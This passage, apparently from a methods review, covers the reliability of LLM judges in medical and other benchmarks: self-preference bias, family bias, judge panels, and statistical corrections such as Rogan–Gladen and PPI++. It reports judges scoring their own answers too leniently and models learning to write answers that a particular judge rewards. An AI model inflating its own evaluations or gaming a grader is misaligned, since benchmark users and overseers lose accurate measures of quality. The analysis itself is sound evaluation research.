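The paper's headline figure, that self-preference skews scores by up to 10 points, comes from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that wrongly passed about half of all failed criteria. GPT-5's 4.6-point skew is more relevant to benchmarks that use a leading model as the judge. The ratio also doesn't always match the effect on scores. Llama 4 Maverick had a low ratio but its score barely changed, and Claude Sonnet's score rose slightly despite a ratio below 1. One reason is that the ratio doesn't count criteria that an answer meets but the judge wrongly fails.

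One problem with using a vote of models as the reference is that some judges helped set the standard for their own answers. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so its apparent impartiality came partly from its own vote. GPT-5 wasn't one of the five voting models, but its ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 without GPT-oss-120B's vote. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio hardly changed.

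The second problem is that mistakes in the vote can make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose chatbot A's answers really meet 80 of 100 criteria and chatbot B's meet 60, and the vote wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that each chatbot meets. The vote then fails 24 criteria for A, 4 of them wrongly, and 43 for B, 3 of them wrongly. A perfect judge would disagree with the vote on 4/24 (17%) of A's failed criteria and 3/43 (7%) of B's. If A were that judge, its ratio would be 2.4 without any bias.

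GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring answers, which could explain some of its ratio. Comparing it only with the other high-scoring models lowered the ratio from 1.54 to 1.38, although GPT-5 was still well ahead of them. Other judges' scores are a better check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5's answers higher than the vote did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher than the vote did, about 3 points more than the Claude models' margins, so a few of those 4.6 points are probably self-preference and the rest may be deserved.

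Gemma 3 4B's bonus for its own answers is harder to explain by careless judging. Careless judges tend to overrate weak answers, and Gemma's were among the weakest, but it overrated the two Llama models' even weaker answers by only 0.5 and 1.6 points.

### Which criteria are most affected

Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 verdicts on 400 HealthBench conversations to find out where self-preference was strongest. The figures below show how much more a feature raised the odds of a mistakenly favourable verdict when the judge had written the answer.

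| Feature of the criterion | Multiplies the odds by | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Describes a fault, such as being too wordy | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that criteria about communication and emergency referrals are more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy. The regression doesn't quite show this, because it compares each theme with criteria that have no theme label. HealthBench separately labels the quality that each criterion assesses, and by that label communication quality was no more vulnerable than accuracy. The effect for faults is real but tiny, and the interval for communication is too wide for the estimate of 6.5 to mean much. The result for emergency referrals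 is the most worrying, because a judge could overlook its own dangerous failure to send someone to hospital.

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

Ansari and colleagues avoided the need for a reference by comparing judges with each other. Their eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked on a medical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The study's main measure is

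self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer.

If the others place an answer 5th on average and its author places it 4th, the result is +1. The average was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured themselves. The study also reports how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's, which is enough to work out the average ranks behind each difference:

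| Judge | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Difference | Difference in consultations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | 2.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | 2.22 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
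| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.81 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Ansari and colleagues infer from the order of these differences that self-preference depends on the judge and not on the quality of its answers. But quality limits how large the difference can be. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its difference could not exceed 1.01 places. It reached 0.97, close to the maximum, while GPT-5.6 Sol's difference was 2.94 out of a possible 3.68.

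Random mistakes can also make a judge look biased towards its own answers, because they pull an answer's average rank towards the middle, which is 4.5. If Opus's answer is nearly always the best, judges that make occasional mistakes will place it about 2nd on average, and an error-free Opus would look biased for placing it 1st. An erratic Qwen judge would rank weak answers too high, including its own. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of its own answers is better evidence of bias. Sol placed them near the top, while the other judges placed them near the middle, where random mistakes have little effect on the average.

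The judges' scores for five broad qualities, each out of 5, can hide self-preference because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked its own answer above 94% of competitors, so it was probably even stricter with theirs. Ranks avoid this problem because a judge's overall strictness doesn't change the order in which it places the answers.

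### What 1.22 places means

Eight answers share eight places, so a judge can't move its own answer up without pushing others down. Suppose every judge lifts its own answer by d places. The other seven answers together fall by d places, or d/7 each on average. Each answer is then d places too high in its own judge's ranking and d/7 places too low in everyone else's, so the measure reads

d + d/7 = 8d/7.

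A value of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 places. The larger figure matters for a benchmark with a single judge, where the gap between that judge's model and the average rival would widen by the full 1.22. With only two answers, the measure would be twice the lift, so results from studies with different numbers of competitors aren't directly comparable.

A one-place difference in rank can reflect a small difference in quality. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 1.25 places apart on average but only 1.24 points apart out of 25. By that rough conversion, a bias of 1.22 places equals about 5 points out of 100, similar to GPT-5's bonus on HealthBench.

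Most of the bias seems to extend to the judge's family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say this can't separate self-preference from family bias, because the average includes each judge's verdict on itself. But the two published averages are enough to estimate both. Let a be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the six judges from other families do, and let s be the same figure for the second model in its family:

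- The family average gives (a + s)/2 = 1.27.
- The main measure gives a − s/7 = 1.22, because the second model is one of the seven "other" judges.

Solving these gives a ≈ 1.39 and s ≈ 1.16. A benchmark that stopped a model from judging itself, but let its sibling judge it, would keep more than four fifths of the bias.

Removing the five broad qualities from the prompt made almost no difference to self-preference. On 100 questions, judges that ranked answers by overall quality alone still favoured their own answers by 1.26 places. Ansari and colleagues take this to suggest that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. That conclusion is too broad, because qualities such as "accuracy" and "completeness" are much vaguer than a HealthBench criterion, and the judges' rankings didn't have to follow their scores.

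### Does the bias grow as a conversation gets longer?

In the 200 simulated consultations, the patient was played by Mistral Small 3.1, which is from a different model family than any of the eight models playing the doctor. Each consultation had eight turns, four of them from the doctor. The judges ranked all eight doctors after 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns, and self-preference averaged 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places, respectively. The differences between these averages could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

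Self-preference stayed steady on average but changed for individual models. Between two and eight turns, GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.77 to 1.20 places, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.05 to 0.65. The models' relative quality as doctors also changed. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best average rank after two turns and the worst after eight, and the share of rivals it placed below itself fell from 73% to 30%. At every length, it still ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges did, a bias that would have seemed to disappear if measured only by how often it picked itself.

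Self-preference was about half as strong in consultations as in single answers, but the medical cases, prompts and length of the material also differed, so the conversation format may not explain the gap. The shorter versions were the first turns of the same consultations, with at most four replies from the doctor. The results provide little evidence about conversations of 30 or 50 turns, where a model's style may become easier to recognize.

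Ansari and colleagues' comparison also can't show which judges are right. GPT-5.6 Sol might be giving its own answers credit for something that physicians also value and the other seven judges all miss.

### Two studies that found almost no self-preference

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports that self-preference fails to appear when judges have a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. The averages, as a share of full marks, were:

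| | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luna as judge | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Sonnet as judge | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 higher than its own, and Sonnet scored its own answers 0.003 higher than Luna's. Sonnet's lead was therefore 0.009 larger when Luna was the judge, a negligible difference in the opposite direction from self-preference.

This contradicts the medical studies less than it seems, because the judge could compare responses with an official answer on 16 of the 24 questions. On a subset of the questions, removing the written criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed agreement between judges (ICC 0.88 before, 0.89 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.63 and raised scores by 0.074. The judges were evidently checking responses against an answer key, which is rarely possible in medical conversations.

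The paper doesn't report self-preference without the official answer, so it can't show that the official answer removed a bias. These two models might not have had one on these questions anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 was also in Ansari and colleagues' study, where it had one of the weaker self-preferences.

The exam study could also have missed a small bias. The answers earned about 87% of the marks, which left only 13% for a judge to award wrongly. On HealthBench, GPT-5 passed an extra 2.9% of its own failures. The same leniency on 13% of the marks would raise a score by about 0.004, too little to stand out beside the table's gaps of 0.003 and 0.012. The study would probably have revealed an effect as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it did not test Sol's preference for its own answers.

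The second contrary result comes from HealthBench itself. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, selected the benchmark's 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every answer. At first, Gemini seemed to favour Google's models strongly, scoring them 0.122 higher (on a scale up to 1) than the other two judges did. But Gemini was generous to everyone. Its scores were 0.077 above the overall average, while Claude's were 0.045 below it and GPT-4.1's were 0.032 below. The difference in leniency between Gemini and the other two is therefore

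0.077 − (−0.045 − 0.032)/2 = 0.116,

which leaves only 0.006 for family bias. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the corrected figures were 0.009 and 0.004, and all three could be zero.

The correction slightly understates any family bias. Each judge's leniency is an average over all 20 models, including three or four from its own developer, so subtracting it also removes 15% to 20% of any real family bias. This doesn't matter much because the corrected figures are so small: the upper ends of their 95% intervals are 0.014 to 0.022.

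These results fit Pombal and colleagues' findings. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only judge in both studies, raised its own HealthBench score by about 1 point out of 100 in Pombal's data and its model family's score by 0.9 points in Flathers and colleagues' data. Flathers and colleagues did not use GPT-5 as a judge, although it had the clearest bias among the stronger judges in Pombal's study. Some judges seem to favour themselves on HealthBench and others don't, so a benchmark needs evidence about the judge it uses.

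### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to combine judges from several developers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea by comparing GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R. Command R comes from Cohere, where the researchers worked. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's majority verdict agreed with human annotators better than GPT-4 did, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.63 to 0.84. On 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the panel's average scores produced a chatbot ranking closer to Arena voters' than GPT-4's scores did. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

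Some of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from a poor GPT-4 prompt. On one set of questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73, which closed most of the gap with the panel's 0.76. On one set of factual questions, each judge overstated its own accuracy more than any other judge overstated it. On another set, Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's accuracy score for a chatbot was from the human score. These errors varied much less between chatbots for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than for GPT-3.5 (6.1 points).

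Averaging scores from several LLM judges reduces the effect of each judge's bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose each of three judges adds 6 points to chatbots from its own developer. Averaging gives those chatbots 2 extra points each, so the comparison among the three developers is fair, but a fourth developer with no judge on the panel has a 2-point disadvantage. If one judge is more biased than the others, its developer also keeps an advantage over the other two.

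Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of the largest model from each of their five families, which decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the panel cut GPT-5's ratio from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, the ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes there were statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues conclude that panels reduce self-preference but don't remove it.

The remaining 4.2, however, probably arose because GPT-5's mistakes were hard for every judge to notice, not because GPT-5 favoured itself. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges also had to pass each faulty program. The same panel had a ratio of only 0.41 for Gemma's programs and 0.48 for Llama's, whose mistakes were presumably more obvious. A panel can therefore reward a chatbot for subtle errors even if no judge favours itself.

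Majority voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% if they all make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues measured this overlap on criteria that all twelve models had failed. The correct verdict was always "not met", so agreement above chance meant that judges were passing the same failures. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, so the judges' mistakes overlapped but were far from identical.

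It's less clear which judges to put on a panel. Pombal and colleagues say that including accurate judges matters most for reducing self-preference, but the regression they cite doesn't show which panels reduce the bias. It predicts the average ratio of a panel's individual members, not the ratio of their combined vote, and panels with more accurate members had higher averages.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* argues that one judge is enough because reliability was 0.92 with both two judges and six. But that figure is the ICC for a single judge, which shouldn't rise with more judges. The formula for averaged ratings gives a reliability of about 0.99 for the mean of six such judges. The paper is right that one judge was reliable on those exam questions, but its figures don't show that a panel adds nothing.

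Benchmarks could instead exclude each judge from scoring its own developer's chatbots. This removes self-preference and most family bias, but it means that different judges score different chatbots. If Flathers and colleagues had done this without correcting for leniency, Google's models would have lost the lenient Gemini judge and dropped by 3.9 points out of 100, while Anthropic's would have lost the strict Claude judge and gained 2.3. To remove biases of less than 1 point, the rule would have created a gap of about 6 points between the two developers.

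Judges can also disagree because one of them has missed something important. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the answer argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. The average, about 3.5, would make a clear violation look like a mediocre answer. Dropping disputed cases isn't safe either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could discard a case in which only one judge noticed a danger.

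### Regrading with a second judge

A cheaper check is to have a second judge grade the saved answers, though the biases this can reveal depend on who developed that judge. In *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered HealthBench questions with and without extra guidance in its prompt. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, then o3 regraded them. With guidance, the context awareness score rose from 0.225 to 0.497 according to GPT-4.1 and from 0.223 to 0.491 according to o3. The judges' other scores matched almost as closely, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was unlikely to reflect one judge's preferences.

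But OpenAI made both judges as well as GPT-5. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's true quality, plus the judge's leniency, plus a bonus b for models from its own developer. For an answer by GPT-5:

- Score from GPT-4.1 = quality + leniency of GPT-4.1 + b
- Score from o3 = quality + leniency of o3 + b

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's removes b, so the two judges would agree equally well whether b was 0 or 10 points. Adding a third or fourth OpenAI judge wouldn't help. A judge from another developer doesn't give the bonus, so its scores would differ from the OpenAI judges' scores by b as well as by leniency. To separate b from leniency, the judges also need to score answers from other developers' models, as they did in HealthBench-Psych.

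Self-preference is less likely to distort the comparison in *Health-SCORE* than this suggests, because GPT-5 wrote the answers in both conditions and a constant bonus from the judge would cancel out of the improvement. The bonus would matter if the guidance made answers more like what OpenAI's judges prefer, or if someone used the same scores to compare GPT-5 with Claude or Gemini.

Liu and colleagues regraded their models' answers with a judge from another developer. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical questions, using a different judge or pair of judges to reward each copy, and tested them on HealthBench's 3,931 English conversations. GPT-4o-mini, which had also rewarded some of the copies, graded the answers first. GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, then graded the same answers.

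| Judge that rewarded the model in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.4 | 35.5 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | −1.2 |

The best model still ranked first under the second judge, GLM, which supports the paper's main result. But the two models trained with a single GPT judge lost the most points. The model trained with GPT-4o scored about as well as the one trained with DeepSeek when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but almost 5 points worse when GLM was. GLM being stricter overall can't explain this, because that would lower every score by a similar amount.

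Two of the models had probably learned in training to write answers that GPT judges score highly. GPT-4o-mini wasn't favouring its own text, since all the answers came from versions of the same Qwen model. Neither excluding OpenAI's chatbots from the ranking nor regrading the answers with GPT-4o would have prevented this bias.

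## Statistical tests and corrections for judge error

Comparing LLM judges with one another can reveal a bias, but it can't show how far any of them is from people's verdicts. To measure that, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. They can use it to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then correct a chatbot's overall score without asking people to label every reply.

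### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that marks replies as good or bad has two error rates that matter. Its sensitivity is the share of truly good replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly bad replies that it fails. ("Truly" here means according to people.)

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's replies are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge passes 540 of the 600 good ones and wrongly passes 120 of the 400 bad ones. It therefore reports a pass rate of 0.66 instead of 0.60. In general, if θ is the true rate and p is the rate the judge reports,

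p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives 0.36/0.60 = 0.60, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

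The direction of the bias depends on the chatbot's true rate of good replies. This judge would score a chatbot with 30% good replies at 48% and one with 90% good replies at 84%, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to 36. It overestimates chatbots with a true rate below 75%, because the bad replies it accepts outnumber the good replies it rejects, and underestimates those above 75%.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every chatbot, every real gap between chatbots shrinks by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here J is 0.6, so the raw scores still rank the chatbots correctly, but the gaps are only 60% of their real size. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0. It gives every chatbot the same score, so no formula can recover the real gaps.

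The same idea works for rating scales, but it needs far more labels. A pass-or-fail judge has two error rates to estimate, while a judge using a five-point scale has 20, because it can mistake each of the five true scores for any of the other four. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale with 200 labelled items. The judge overused the middle of the scale, and the correction reduced this overall. In one middle category, however, the true count was 300, the raw estimate was 322 and the corrected estimate was 280, so the error only fell from 22 to 20.

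They also tried the pass-or-fail version on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and six chatbots from 2023. They used 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and corrected each chatbot's win rate on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. The average bias fell close to zero for all six chatbots. But the calibration votes came from the same comparisons as the test votes, so the result doesn't show that error rates measured on one chatbot are valid for another.

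### Reusing error rates for another chatbot

Estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new chatbot saves on expensive human labels, but it is safe only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every chatbot. Some judges don't. On HealthBench, for example, GPT-5 wrongly passed more of its own failures than of unrelated models' failures.

Suppose chatbot B is exactly as good as chatbot A in the example above, but the judge's specificity on B is 0.60 instead of 0.70. B's raw score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

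| Chatbot | True rate | Raw score | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.600 |

The raw scores show a false gap of 4 points, and correcting them with A's error rates widens it to 6.7 points.

This happens because the correction divides the gap between the raw scores by J. The judge created this gap, so dividing by 0.6 only enlarges it. With a J of 0.2, the same 4 points would become 20. Dividing by J would be right if the gap were real, since the judge would have shrunk it.

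### Adding a human-labelled average

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version of it, PPI++, as

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the test replies − judge's average on the labelled replies).

Suppose people label 200 of chatbot A's replies and find 55% of them good. The judge passes 63% of those 200 replies and 66% of the chatbot's other replies. The labelled sample was apparently a little worse than usual, so the estimate should go up. With λ at 0.6, it becomes 55% + 0.6 × (66% − 63%) = 56.8%, closer to the true rate of 60%.

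The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. When there are many more judged replies than labelled ones, the best value is about θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the average of the human labels. A poor judge therefore does little to improve the estimate, but it doesn't magnify errors as it does in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

PPI++ needs human labels for each chatbot because it starts from the human average for that chatbot's replies. Chatbot A's 55% would be a poor starting point for estimating the true rate of a much better chatbot. Fiedler proves that PPI++ can't avoid this requirement. If the judge's error rates are the same on both chatbots, the gap between its scores for them is J times the real gap. Getting from A's human average to the other chatbot's true rate therefore requires λ = 1/J, which turns the PPI++ formula into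 the Rogan–Gladen one.

PPI++ is reliable only if the labelled replies are typical of the test. If people label A's replies to unusually hard questions, and only 30% of those replies are good, the judge will pass 48% of them and PPI++ will estimate A's overall rate of good replies at about 0.4. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.60, provided the judge's two error rates are the same on hard questions. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. For comparing chatbots, though, PPI++ is better because it protects against a judge that treats chatbots differently, which researchers can't prevent. They can avoid an unusual sample by labelling replies at random.

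### How precise is a corrected score?

Correcting a score makes it less precise, because the calibration set is itself a small sample. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of replies the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more replies. The other two depend on human labels, and dividing by J² magnifies all three.

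The table applies this to chatbot A, with 5,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones chosen at random:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw judge score | 0.66 | ±0.013 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.60 | ±0.089 |
| Human labels alone | 0.60 | ±0.068 |
| PPI++ | 0.60 | ±0.054 |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than a simple average of the 200 labels, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use their direct evidence about the chatbot.

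Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for their method to beat human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. In their Arena test of corrected win rates, the 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar strength.

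Researchers can estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, instead of deriving a formula for every case. Fiedler draws the calibration and test items separately, with replacement, recalculates the corrected score, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. When two chatbots answer the same questions, each draw keeps both answers to a question together.

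In a dialogue benchmark, the unit to draw is usually the whole conversation. Replies in the same conversation share a user, a topic and often a mistake, so ten replies from one conversation contain less information than ten from different ones. For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 conversations of ten replies each, a pass rate of 66% and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts within a conversation. Treating the 2,000 replies as independent gives a margin of error of ±2.1 points. The correct margin is ±4.0 points, because the replies contain only as much information as about 540 independent ones. Drawing whole conversations accounts for this correlation. The calibration set should also be drawn by conversation if its labels come from several turns per conversation.

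None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of experts. If the same three physicians labelled the whole calibration set, every draw reflects their shared labelling habits.

### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler tested how the corrections fail, first in simulations where chatbot B was truly 5 points better than chatbot A. When the judge had a J of 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Using separate error rates for each chatbot removed much of the bias but left wide intervals. PPI++ was the most reliable. The simulated data fitted the assumptions of the methods that use separate labels, so these results are probably close to the best those methods can do.

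The case study uses exam questions, not dialogue. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges read their reasoning with the final answer removed. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler applied error rates measured on Qwen to both models. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, where a positive number means that Gemma was better:

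| Method | Maths (true gap 0.3) | Biology (true gap 4.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared method | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
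| PPI++, twice as many labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw scores put Qwen well ahead. The shared correction increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points, and neither interval contained the true value. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking.

Most of the judge error came from sensitivity. Mistral passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler asked the judges whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but counted a rejection as an error if the model had chosen the right letter. A model can choose the right letter for a bad reason, so some of the rejections counted as errors may have been correct.

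PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen in biology but greatly overstated the gap. An unlucky split of the questions could explain this. The published error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. PPI++ started from that gap, and the judges were too inaccurate to correct it. This result comes from one split of one set of questions, so it doesn't show how often PPI++ would fail.

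### Checking whether error rates can be shared

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. Corrected scores will be unstable if J is low. If ΔJ is clearly different from zero, the two models' scores shouldn't be corrected with the same error rates. Both warning signs appeared in biology, where Mistral's J was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen.

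A ΔJ near zero is weaker evidence that sharing the correction is safe. In maths, the interval for ΔJ included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model.

One reason is that J can stay the same while both error rates change. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 on chatbot A to 0.60 on chatbot B, as before, but its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 1. J is 0.6 on both, so ΔJ is zero. If 60% of each chatbot's replies are good, B's raw score is 0.76, and correcting it with A's error rates gives 0.767 instead of 0.60. This creates a false gap of 16.7 points between the chatbots, which ΔJ does not detect.

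Something similar happened with the engineering questions. Mistral's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma (0.64) than on Qwen (0.80), but a small difference in sensitivity in the other direction partly offset this, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction gave a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2. Fiedler's checklist also includes sensitivity and specificity, and researchers should compare those separately instead of relying on ΔJ.

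Small calibration sets can also miss important differences in the judge's error rates between chatbots. With 100 bad replies labelled for each chatbot, a researcher would detect a drop in specificity from 0.70 to 0.60 only about a third of the time. A researcher who has labelled enough replies from each chatbot to check that the error rates match can use those labels for PPI++ and no longer needs to assume that they match. Sharing error rates across chatbots therefore saves money only if the rates, once checked, stay the same on later test sets.

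### Can the judge replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether researchers can use an LLM instead of another human rater. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three physicians rate 100 replies. The test sets aside physician A and checks, for each reply, whether A or the LLM agrees more closely with the other two. They tie on 70 replies, A does better on 18, and the LLM does better on 12. If ties count for both, A does at least as well as the LLM on 88% of replies, and the LLM does at least as well as A on 82%.

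Because the LLM is cheaper, the researchers subtract an allowance, ε, from physician A's 88% before comparing the two. With an ε of 0.2, the LLM's 82% has to be significantly above 68%, and it is (p = 0.006). They then repeat the comparison for the other physicians, adjust for running several tests, and accept the LLM if it beats at least half of the physicians.

With an ε of 0.1, the same LLM would have to beat 78%, and its lead would no longer be significant (p = 0.23). Results depend heavily on the choice of ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four LLMs, nearly all failed below 0.05 and nearly all passed above 0.3. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since experts cost more. This gives an LLM the most room for error when it replaces experts, often on the tasks where errors do the most harm. They allow other values if users justify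 them, and the designers of a safety benchmark would have good reason to choose a smaller one.

The researchers tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench. That result is based on 120 comparisons with about two annotators each, and because the test sets one annotator aside, it usually measured agreement with a single person. GPT-4o passed on a dataset about emotional support for queer young people, beating three of the four experts. But when the researchers tested that dataset's ten qualities separately, every LLM passed on sensitivity to the user and failed on the same four others. An LLM can therefore pass overall while judging some qualities badly.

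A skewed set of ratings can also let a weak judge pass. In one dataset of summaries, 89% of human ratings for consistency were the top score. A small Mistral model passed the test for consistency, apparently because it gave top scores about as often. The researchers propose giving rare ratings more weight.

A more basic limit for benchmarks is that the test pools replies from all the chatbots, so, like any overall agreement figure, it can miss a bias towards one of them. Running the test separately for each chatbot would help.

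Large benchmarks often have different people rate different items, which makes it hard to set one annotator aside. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles this by repeatedly drawing a few human ratings for each item and replacing one with the LLM's. The LLM passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough, and LLMs passed in roughly half of the setups. Like the original test, it measures whether the LLM agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, so it can't detect a mistake that the LLM and the annotators all make.

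### When more than one rating is defensible

All these methods treat a person's label as the right answer, or at least as that person's whole opinion. But a rater may think a reply could reasonably pass or fail, depending on how they read the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making raters choose one answer hides this.

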